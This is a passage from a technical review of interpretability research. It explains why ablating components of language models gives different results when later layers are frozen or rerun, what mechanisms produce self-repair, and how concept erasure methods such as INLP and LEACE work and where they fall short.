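| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the frozen calculation gives a loss of about 0.8 logits in the margin, but when the later layers are rerun, the margin is slightly larger than before the ablation. The frozen result therefore has the wrong sign. In the three larger models, 54% to 68% of the calculated loss reaches the output, so the frozen figure is 1.5 to 1.9 times the actual loss.

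For the last column, Gupta and colleagues held the later heads that respond most helpfully, and those that normally suppress the predicted name, at their clean outputs and reran everything else. In the 410M and 1.4B models, this partial freezing gives a result between the other two. (At 1.4B, it also changed the ablation a little, reducing the removed contribution to 0.71.) In the other four models, the loss is larger than with everything frozen, and at 2.8B it is twice as large. This is probably because freezing the helpful responses to an ablation leaves the harmful ones in place. Two studies that both report "freezing downstream heads" may therefore get very different results from the same ablation if they freeze different heads.

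The gap can also change the conclusion about what the model would answer. As Gupta and colleagues removed more retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, the average margin in the frozen calculation eventually became negative, meaning the model should prefer the wrong name. When the later layers were rerun, the average margin was still positive.

Later layers can also compensate for damage other than ablation. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a poor rounding method, so this result shows how much the later layers can compensate for, not what ordinary compression does. With better rounding, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. In the OPT models they tested, it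 rose from 41% in the smallest to 98% in the largest.

These trends suggest that frozen results become more accurate as models grow, at least for retrieving names in a fixed sentence template. This may not hold for other tasks. The 7B Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, while the Pythia model of almost the same size restored about a third. The two experiments differ in the prompts, the size of the ablated part and the replacement value, and any of these could matter as much as the number of parameters. The amount of repair also depends on which heads are removed. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random half of nearly all the heads in each model, including many that might have compensated, the average repair varied around zero.

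### Large direct effects that the answer does not need

A frozen ablation can overstate a component's importance even when no other component compensates for its removal. One cause is erasure, in which a later component routinely cancels an earlier one's output.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They measured how much of head 0.2's output remained in the residual stream at each depth, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The value stayed close to 1 until the attention heads in layer 2, and then dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they remove about 91% of its output.

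To check whether those six heads were writing in that direction for unrelated reasons, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output only from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values. The share still present after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91. Most of the deletion was therefore a response to what head 0.2 had written.

They then took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples of text and computed how much each part of the model contributed to the difference between their logits. For every logit that head 0.2 appeared to contribute, the response of the layer 2 heads cancelled 0.61 on average. Where a frozen ablation of head 0.2 would show a loss of 1 logit, allowing only this response would reduce the loss to 0.39. Freezing also makes the layer 2 heads look harmful to the prediction, when much of what they do is remove a vector that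 would otherwise have distorted it.

A more basic error is to credit a head for an answer when its output doesn't depend on the prompt. Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose natural next word is one that head 0.2 always promotes, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the head substantial credit for "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text 300 times, its contribution stayed the same, so it cannot have derived the answer from the sentence. In the same test, the contributions of the four other heads with the most credit on each prompt changed sharply.

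Direct logit attribution corresponds to zero ablation. Resample ablation would have exposed this mistake without rerunning the later layers, because head 0.2 contributes the same amount on other text and so its direct effect would be close to zero. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining attribution with interventions that let the later layers respond. They studied only one head closely, in a very small model, so their result shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

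Current models show signs of a similar mismatch. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) examines how models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families find a fact buried in a long text. It compares two groups of heads whose direct contributions to the correct answer's logit are about equally large in absolute value. The first group's contribution comes from the passage containing the fact, while the second group's comes mainly from elsewhere in the text. Removing the first group made the models' written answers much worse, but removing the second did no more harm than removing random heads. The answers' score measures how closely their wording matches a reference answer, so it would miss a fall in the logit too small to change any words. Even so, ranking heads by the size of their direct contribution would have put both groups near the top.

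The result also depends on how far the model's preferred token leads the alternative. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied errors in which a model swaps a plus and a minus mid-calculation. In five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, direct logit attribution pointed to MLP layers in roughly the last quarter of the network. Agarwal and colleagues then subtracted a single direction associated with the sign from the residual stream. This flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in integration problems in Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4, where the attribution looked equally clear.

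Phi-4 spreads the decision over about 15 layers, and the sign it writes leads the alternative by a median of 17.8 logits. A component that contributes 3 logits to such a lead has a large direct effect, but removing that contribution could leave the answer unchanged even without self-repair. A direct effect in logits is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how far the model's answer leads the alternative.

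### Why late layers are usually safer

Frozen and recomputed ablation should agree best when the ablation barely changes the later layers' outputs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and recording how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the final prediction about as strongly. Layers in the second half seem to make fairly independent adjustments to the prediction, which frozen ablation is well suited to measuring.

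This is compatible with the strong compensation at layer 23 of 32 in Chinchilla and in the later heads that Rushing and Nanda tested. Csordás and colleagues measured the length of the change relative to the length of the layer's whole output, but a logit is affected only by the part of the change that points towards its token. Suppose each of four later layers writes a vector of length 10, and an ablation changes each by 0.5, or 5%. If all four changes point towards the correct token, and a step of length 1 in that direction raises its logit by 1, together they raise it by 2, enough to cancel a large direct effect. Small changes in the later layers therefore make it more likely, but not certain, that the results with and without rerunning those layers will agree.

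The same experiment suggests how much error comes from reusing old keys and values. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the computations at later tokens hardly changed, except in a few layers at the very top. Keeping the cache from the unedited run after editing a late layer should therefore cause little error in most cases. Cached keys and values can still change the output when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, as when Huang and Liu's edit to layer 29 of Qwen3-4B changed the next digit through the cache alone.

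*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a comparison of everyday reasoning in people and language models, found a strong correlation between the direct logit attribution of heads and the effect of actually ablating them. That supports using attribution to choose heads for that set of prompts, but it doesn't show that the two measurements match in size. If every head's total effect were 30% of its direct effect, the correlation would be perfect and every frozen result would still be more than three times too large.

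### Effects that appear only in the rerun

A frozen ablation can also make the opposite error and miss an important component, as it does with Chinchilla's early layers, which mostly prepare information for later ones. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, then ran the rest. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, and the middle layers were the more dispensable ones, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding, so without it the rest of the network receives input it was never trained to handle. They measured only total effects, but if a first layer has as little direct effect as Chinchilla's early layers, a frozen ablation would rank it among the least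 important parts of the model.

This error may be the more common one in some other transformers. In 2026, researchers repeated the comparison of direct and total effects on four tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels in a second table. Earlier evidence for self-repair in such models came from skipping a layer and reading a prediction at each later depth. The predictions got worse and then recovered, which could mean either that later layers compensated for the loss or that the skipped layer had added little that the later layers needed. Total effects alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

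The new test used 15 datasets with two possible labels and replaced one layer's output at a time. The total effect was rarely smaller than the direct effect, the opposite of what McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla. A large direct effect with almost no total effect, the sign of strong self-repair, appeared in 11% of the combinations of layer and dataset for LimiX-2M and in at most 2% for each of the other three models. Both effects were close to zero more often, in 16% of combinations for LimiX-2M, 41% for TabICL, 44% for Mitra and 78% for TabFM.

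The researchers also fitted a line for each layer, like those for Chinchilla. In three of the four models, even the best-fitting layer showed almost no relation between its direct effect and the response of later layers. TabICL had one layer with a moderately good fit ($R^2$ of 0.58), but the layers after it tended to add about 0.4 units of damage for every unit of direct effect. A frozen ablation of that layer would therefore understate its importance.

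## How do later layers offset what was removed?

An ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so a later component can offset the loss only because its input has changed. Researchers have traced this offsetting to attention heads, MLP neurons, the softmax that sets attention weights, and the final normalisation. Some components contribute almost nothing to the answer in a clean run and start to help after the ablation. Others work against the answer in a clean run and do so less once the ablation removes the signal they respond to. Both changes raise the answer's logit, but they support different conclusions about what the removed component was doing.

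### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first saw self-repair in the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues had found three heads that copy the correct name to the output (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). To check whether they had missed any others, they mean-ablated all three at once and reran the rest of the model. The margin between the two names fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads with a large direct effect and called the eight strongest new ones backup name movers.

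Despite their name, these eight heads were already active in the clean run. Four behaved much like the three main heads. Two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause, which is also "John". A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the difference between their logits, so it looks inactive by this measure.

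*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes the backup heads change. A head's queries depend on what earlier heads wrote at the same position. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights that the backup heads attend less to "Mary" when a name mover has already copied it. Removing the name mover removes this influence, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. They also removed, from the input to the later heads' queries, just the part of the name mover's output that raises the logit for "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so some other part of the output must matter, but they did not identify it.

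McGrath and colleagues saw a similar response in whole layers of Chinchilla. In the examples they show, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the contributions of the other later attention layers barely changed. Layer 20 may also have supplied information that later layers would otherwise have read from the ablated one, but they did not run the further ablations needed to test this.

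### Heads that suppress the predicted token

GPT-2 small also has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text, which they call copy suppression. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

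The weights support this description for most of the vocabulary. When the model is predicting a given token, the head matches most strongly with that same token in 95.72% of cases. For 84.70% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions, measured on ordinary text and not just the Mary and John prompts.

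Copy suppression produces self-repair without a backup component taking over. If an ablation removes the heads that predicted "Mary", head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, and its negative contribution shrinks. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the change in each later head's contribution to the margin as a share of the total change. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total. Backup heads also accounted for some of it, but their contributions were not strongly negative before the ablation and became positive after it.

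Heads that lower the answer's logit can have backups too. When head 10.7 lowers a token's logit, head 11.10 in the next layer has less to suppress, so ablating head 10.7 tends to make head 11.10 suppress more. A frozen ablation of head 10.7 leaves out this response, so it can overstate how much the logit would rise.

### Neurons that erase less

MLP layers can also offset an ablation. In Chinchilla, late MLP layers often lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token in the clean run. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention layer that had been promoting this token, the MLP layers lowered its logit less. When they ablated early layers, later attention layers played a considerably larger part in the response. When they ablated layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

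Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons and called it anti-erasure. In Pythia-160M, they resample-ablated head 10.11, which sits just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. The neuron that repaired the most on each of these tokens usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards. The MLP layer as a whole mostly had a positive direct effect on these tokens, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure inside it.

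A few neurons can restore a large share of what a head contributed. On the tokens where head 30.8 in Llama-7B had its largest direct effects, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But Rushing and Nanda picked that neuron separately for each token after seeing the result, which favours large values. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also change a little, in directions that largely cancel out. The top few neurons can therefore repair more in total than the layer as a whole.

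The neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Freezing one short list of neurons would therefore not block anti-erasure across varied text.

### Attention weights that add up to one

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) describe a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so if the score for one position falls, the other positions gain weight. This hides the loss whenever those other positions hold similar information.

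Suppose a head reads from three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing a score means setting it so low that its position gets no weight.

| Scores removed | Attention weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

When an attention head can read the same information from two positions, removing either attention score alone makes no difference, but removing both changes the output completely. This affects ablations of earlier components that influence where a later head attends. Removing such a component may lower one score, but the head then reads the information from the other position, which hides its dependence on the component. A frozen ablation also hides this dependence because it holds the later head's output at its clean value, blocking the only route by which the earlier component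 acts.

Methods that use gradients have the same blind spot. Let $a_j$ be the score for position $j$ and $s_j$ its weight. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which a logit $z$ rises with weight on that position, and $\bar g$ the weighted average of $g$ over all positions. The derivation that Edin and colleagues give then simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(g_j - \bar g)$$

If every position with substantial weight helps the answer about equally, $g_j$ is close to $\bar g$ and the gradient is close to zero, even if the answer depends heavily on those positions together.

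To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked for attention patterns in which several positions contributed to the output. They removed the two largest scores separately and then jointly. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, on fact-checking prompts, the joint effect consistently exceeded the sum of the separate effects. They measured the change at the attention output, without rerunning the rest of the model, to exclude other kinds of self-repair. Their experiment therefore shows that the mechanism operates, but not how much of the self-repair in the final logits comes from it.

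### The final normalisation

The final normalisation can offset part of a loss even if no later head or neuron responds. If an ablation shortens the final hidden state, the scale factor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. For a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's logit as

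$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here "logit" is the clean value and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated at the clean scale. The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the head's lost direct effect, slightly enlarged.

Suppose the clean logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. The offset is smaller if the researcher reports the margin between "Mary" and "John". That margin averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, so the same change in scale adds back only 0.07. Normalisation should therefore matter less in experiments that compare two tokens than in those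 that track one token's logit.

Ablations tend to shorten the state because components often write in similar directions. When one head strongly raises the correct token's logit, others probably do too, so subtracting its output shortens the state along the direction they share. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore that length. Rushing and Nanda tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale factor fell, amplifying the remaining logits, on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

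They chose that head because it showed the effect well. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer could even raise the correct token's logit on tokens where that head had been increasing it. Only the normalisation could have changed in response, since no attention or MLP layer came after the head.

To estimate normalisation's effect more widely, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remaining self-repair to normalisation. This gave an estimate of about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they write that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different ratio. If a model restores half of a head's direct effect, and normalisation restores 30% of that direct effect, then normalisation accounts for 60% of the self-repair. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters,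 not as a precise measurement.

### Was the opposition there before the ablation?

The early papers describe self-repair as a response that begins with the damage. Wang and colleagues wrote that backup heads take over the name movers' role, and McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after a monster that grows new heads. Rushing and Nanda found the process so noisy that they doubted it had a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues later argued that it does, because later components already respond to the signal with a fixed sensitivity, mostly by opposing it, and ablating the signal removes that opposition.

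An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it may not distinguish a component that responds in proportion to the damage from one that does nothing until the damage passes a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the damage in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, with one true and one false. The outcome was the difference between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They also measured how later parts of the network responded to the core.

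1. Record the core neuron's activation on a statement and on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values, and $\Delta$ the partner's value minus the statement's.
2. Set the core neuron to $m - \lambda\Delta/2$. The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At +1 the neuron keeps its clean value. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal points to the wrong verdict.
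3. Keep the core at that dose and give one later neuron the value it has on the partner statement. The core in the partner's run follows the same rule, which puts it equally far from the midpoint on the other side.
4. Measure how far the margin falls because of step 3. This is the later neuron's contribution $E$ at that dose.
5. Repeat for other doses.

Ahmad and colleagues call this a nested intervention, because the test of the later neuron takes place inside a model they have already altered. Everything after the later neuron reruns, so $E$ is a total effect and includes influence that passes through further layers. They found that it roughly follows a straight line,

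$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where $r$ is the later unit, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what it contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is its sensitivity to the core. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay.

The fitted lines for two counterweights on true statements give these contributions to the margin, in logits.

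| Dose | Core signal | Neuron 13033, layer 27, Qwen | Neuron 8972, layer 23, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Clean | −2.94 | −0.043 |
| 0 | Removed | −1.78 | −0.011 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.62 | +0.021 |

Removing the core's signal raises the Qwen neuron's contribution by 1.16 logits, which an ablation study would classify as self-repair. But the contribution still counts against the correct verdict at all three doses. The much weaker Llama neuron's contribution changes sign across the doses. Someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that the removal had switched the neuron on, but its contribution changes by the same amount at each step.

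Of the 81 later units tested, mostly MLP neurons, 68 reliably tracked the core. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. We can separately test whether the response is linear by checking how well lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predict the results at +½ and −½. The $R^2$ was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral.

These extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's precision-weighted squared error. The response is therefore slightly curved, though allowing for the curve changed the typical slope by at most 2.5%. Beyond −1 the response levels off. These results are strong evidence against an abrupt switch in most of these units, but weaker evidence for an exact straight line.

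Later units tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This is some further support for the view that the sensitivity belongs to the trained network and isn't an artefact of the intervention. But the same alignment predicts the size of a unit's clean contribution about equally well, and it doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

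Resample ablation can also make the measured repair look noisy. Suppose a researcher replaces the core's value with one drawn at random from other statements, half of them true and half false. A value from a statement of the same kind is near +1 and changes little, while one from the opposite kind is near −1 and reverses the signal. The measured repair then varies from draw to draw, even though every later unit follows a fixed rule.

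Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether rescaling by the final normalisation could have produced the changes. In three example neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change at the most extreme dose and 0.6% at a dose of −1. Rescaling also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. These results are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Rushing and Nanda measured how much rescaling lifts the correct token's logit after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it inflates one neuron's contribution after a swap. A swap replaces the core neuron's value with another and need not shorten the hidden state. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not apply to deletions.

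Ahmad and colleagues repeated the dose experiment on GPT-2 small's name task, with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in later layers that earlier work had linked to the task, seven responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Head 11.10's response was curved at first but became nearly straight when they controlled head 10.7 along with the core. That fits the earlier finding that head 11.10 responds to what head 10.7 has already suppressed.

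Five of the seven were backup heads, and calling them "counterweights" can mislead. The word describes only the slope, and a head that adds nothing in the clean run but gradually more as the core weakens also has a negative slope. The result shows that these backup heads respond gradually, but not that they opposed the correct name in the clean run. The idea of released opposition therefore fits the suppressing heads and the Qwen neuron better than the backup heads.

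In the main study, Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task and read the verdict at a single answer position. They selected units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. They acknowledge that some components may be almost insensitive to the core in the clean model and become active only after an ablation, and their results don't rule this out.

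How later layers offset a removal affects which components deserve credit for a prediction. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal. Both caused the death, even though removing one shot would not have prevented it. Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have died of cancer if he had survived Sarajevo, but cancer did not cause his actual death. By this reasoning, a name mover keeps the credit for its contribution in the clean run even if a backup head that was inactive in that run could have replaced it, and the backup head gets none. A suppressing head is different because it already cancels part of the name mover's contribution in the clean run, so the name mover's direct effect overstates its net influence on the prediction.

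### Why self-repair exists

Language models do not lose attention heads in normal use, so, as McGrath and colleagues point out, using parameters to protect against such damage seems wasteful.

Self-repair can occur without dropout, a method that randomly sets some values to zero during training and so trains a network not to rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes self-repair, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and the Pythia models, also trained without it, show self-repair too. Dropout could still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, but Pythia also uses separate matrices for its embedding and output, while GPT-2 uses one for both, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

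McGrath and colleagues offer another explanation, based on robustness. Training updates might occasionally break a component, and a network that tolerated this would learn better. They call this "natural dropout" and say that it is a conjecture they did not test.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the same later neurons respond to the core in the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning, so whatever produces these responses is at work during pretraining. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the base versions restored a larger share of the lost margin than the tuned ones (24% to 25% against 8% to 11% in Mistral).

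Rushing and Nanda propose that self-repair follows from how a transformer builds up its prediction. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the hidden state holds a draft prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. If several heads can perform the same task, the earliest one performs it and leaves a signal that the task is complete, so the later ones don't repeat it. If an ablation removes the first head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task instead.

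Several observations fit this. The backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. They also begin to copy names in the Mary and John task when they receive the hidden state that the name movers normally read. Some heads do less when their input already contains their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium to the state that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell. Other heads wrote more instead.

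Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the iterative refinement hypothesis. Heads that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, don't seem to have backups, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal. The Mary and John circuit also includes steps that must happen in order, such as detecting the repeated name before steering the name movers away from it. Iterative refinement may therefore explain the repair of late heads that write predictions, but not how a model would compensate for losing the heads that prepare their input.

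Suppression may be useful even when nothing has been removed. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, and Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads working against the correct name help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They caution that this could be incidental, and that the head may instead form to counter earlier heads that copy words too readily. Either way, the head would be useful on ordinary text, and its contribution to self-repair would be a side effect. Self-repair is also a side effect of the final normalisation and the softmax, which are part of the architecture and respond to any change in their input.

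Backup heads are harder to explain as a side effect, because they make their main contribution to the name task only after the ablation. Iterative refinement has the most experimental support of the proposed explanations, while robustness to accidents in training has not been tested.

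## Can the removed information survive in another encoding?

Researchers often want to know whether a model uses some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. Usually no single head or layer holds such a property, so they edit the hidden state until a classifier can no longer predict the property from it. If the model's predictions get worse, it probably used the property. If they don't, the model may have ignored it, or later components may have offset the loss, as they do after other ablations. The edit may also have failed, because the information can remain in the state in a form the classifier misses, it can exist at another token, or later layers can work it out again.

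### Three ways to erase a property

Concept erasure starts from a set of hidden states with labels, such as "noun" or "verb". A linear classifier predicts the label from a weighted sum of the state's entries. These weights define a direction, and the classifier uses only the part of the state along that direction. Removing this part makes the classifier useless, but a new classifier may still predict the label from other directions.

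Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the removal, a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every state the part that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

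INLP can remove more than necessary. Suppose the hidden states of singular nouns average (1, 1), those of plural nouns average (−1, −1), and either coordinate is enough to tell them apart. If the first classifier uses only the first coordinate, INLP deletes that coordinate. The next classifier uses the second coordinate, so INLP deletes that too, and nothing is left of the state. But the two averages differ only along one diagonal, so removing that single direction would make both averages zero and keep the other diagonal, which may hold unrelated information.

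Mean projection removes exactly this difference between averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tested it on word embeddings in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), and found that one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. They point out that the classifiers INLP typically trains depend mainly on examples near the boundary between two classes, so the directions they find can fail to reflect where most of the examples lie. When they added random projections after the mean projection, the overall effect on the embeddings resembled INLP's. The later rounds of INLP may therefore do little more than random projections would.

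Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues put this approach on a firmer footing in *LEACE* (2023). They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average state. Many edits achieve this. Theirs, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance. With $\mu$ as the average state, the edit is

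$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model that reads text in both directions and whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase information about part of speech, which had 18 possible labels. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common label.

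### What linear erasure leaves behind

None of these methods guarantees that a nonlinear classifier can't recover the removed information. After Ravfogel and colleagues edited word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6% after mean projection.

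A state can fully encode a property that no linear classifier can detect. Suppose singular nouns have the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and plural nouns have (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both classes average (0, 0), so linear erasure has nothing to remove. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every singular noun and −1 for every plural noun, and an MLP layer can learn to distinguish them.

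The same pattern can occur when one of the coordinates represents a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unreadable in a dataset of many professions but readable among the nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this leakage and adds that a linear score can still help tell two groups apart when their average scores are equal. For example, if one group always scores 0, and the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both average 0. But a member of the second group outscores a member of the first nine times out of ten.

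Nonlinear erasure methods exist, but they tend to remove more of the state. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a property becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a state could contain the property in encrypted form.

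### Erasing properties from BERT's last layer

*Amnesic Probing* uses INLP to test whether BERT needs grammatical properties to predict words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues first gave BERT complete sentences and asked it to output each word it had just read. They erased one property at a time from the last hidden state and passed the result straight to the word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had. Before any edit, BERT output the correct word about 94% of the time.

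| Property erased | Directions removed | Classifier accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (dependency label) | 738 | 76.00% | 12.31% | 7.05% |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 585 | 89.50% | 56.47% | 12.31% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 264 | 92.34% | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.53% | 92.56% | 83.14% |
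| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12% | 93.75% | 94.21% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09% | 93.86% | 94.32% |

Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, far below the random control. Erasing phrase boundaries raised accuracy slightly, although a linear classifier could find the boundaries fairly well. Classifier accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure across the six properties, which is a small sample. But the phrase boundaries alone show that a classifier can detect a property that this last step doesn't depend on.

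Elazar and colleagues checked whether INLP had removed more than the property by giving the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retraining the word-prediction layer. With coarse part of speech, accuracy returned to 97.26%. Adding labels to an unedited state also improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so a full recovery should exceed the original figure. With grammatical roles, accuracy reached only 73.78%, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

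They then hid each word behind a mask, so that BERT had to guess it from context, as it does in training. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.55%. Erasing phrase boundaries now had a small effect. Accuracy fell from 57.71% to 56.89% without phrase starts and to 56.19% without phrase ends, slightly more than when random directions were erased.

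Accuracy fell most for function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% for masked determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". It replaced 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks with a noun or verb, up from 200.

### Erasure at earlier layers

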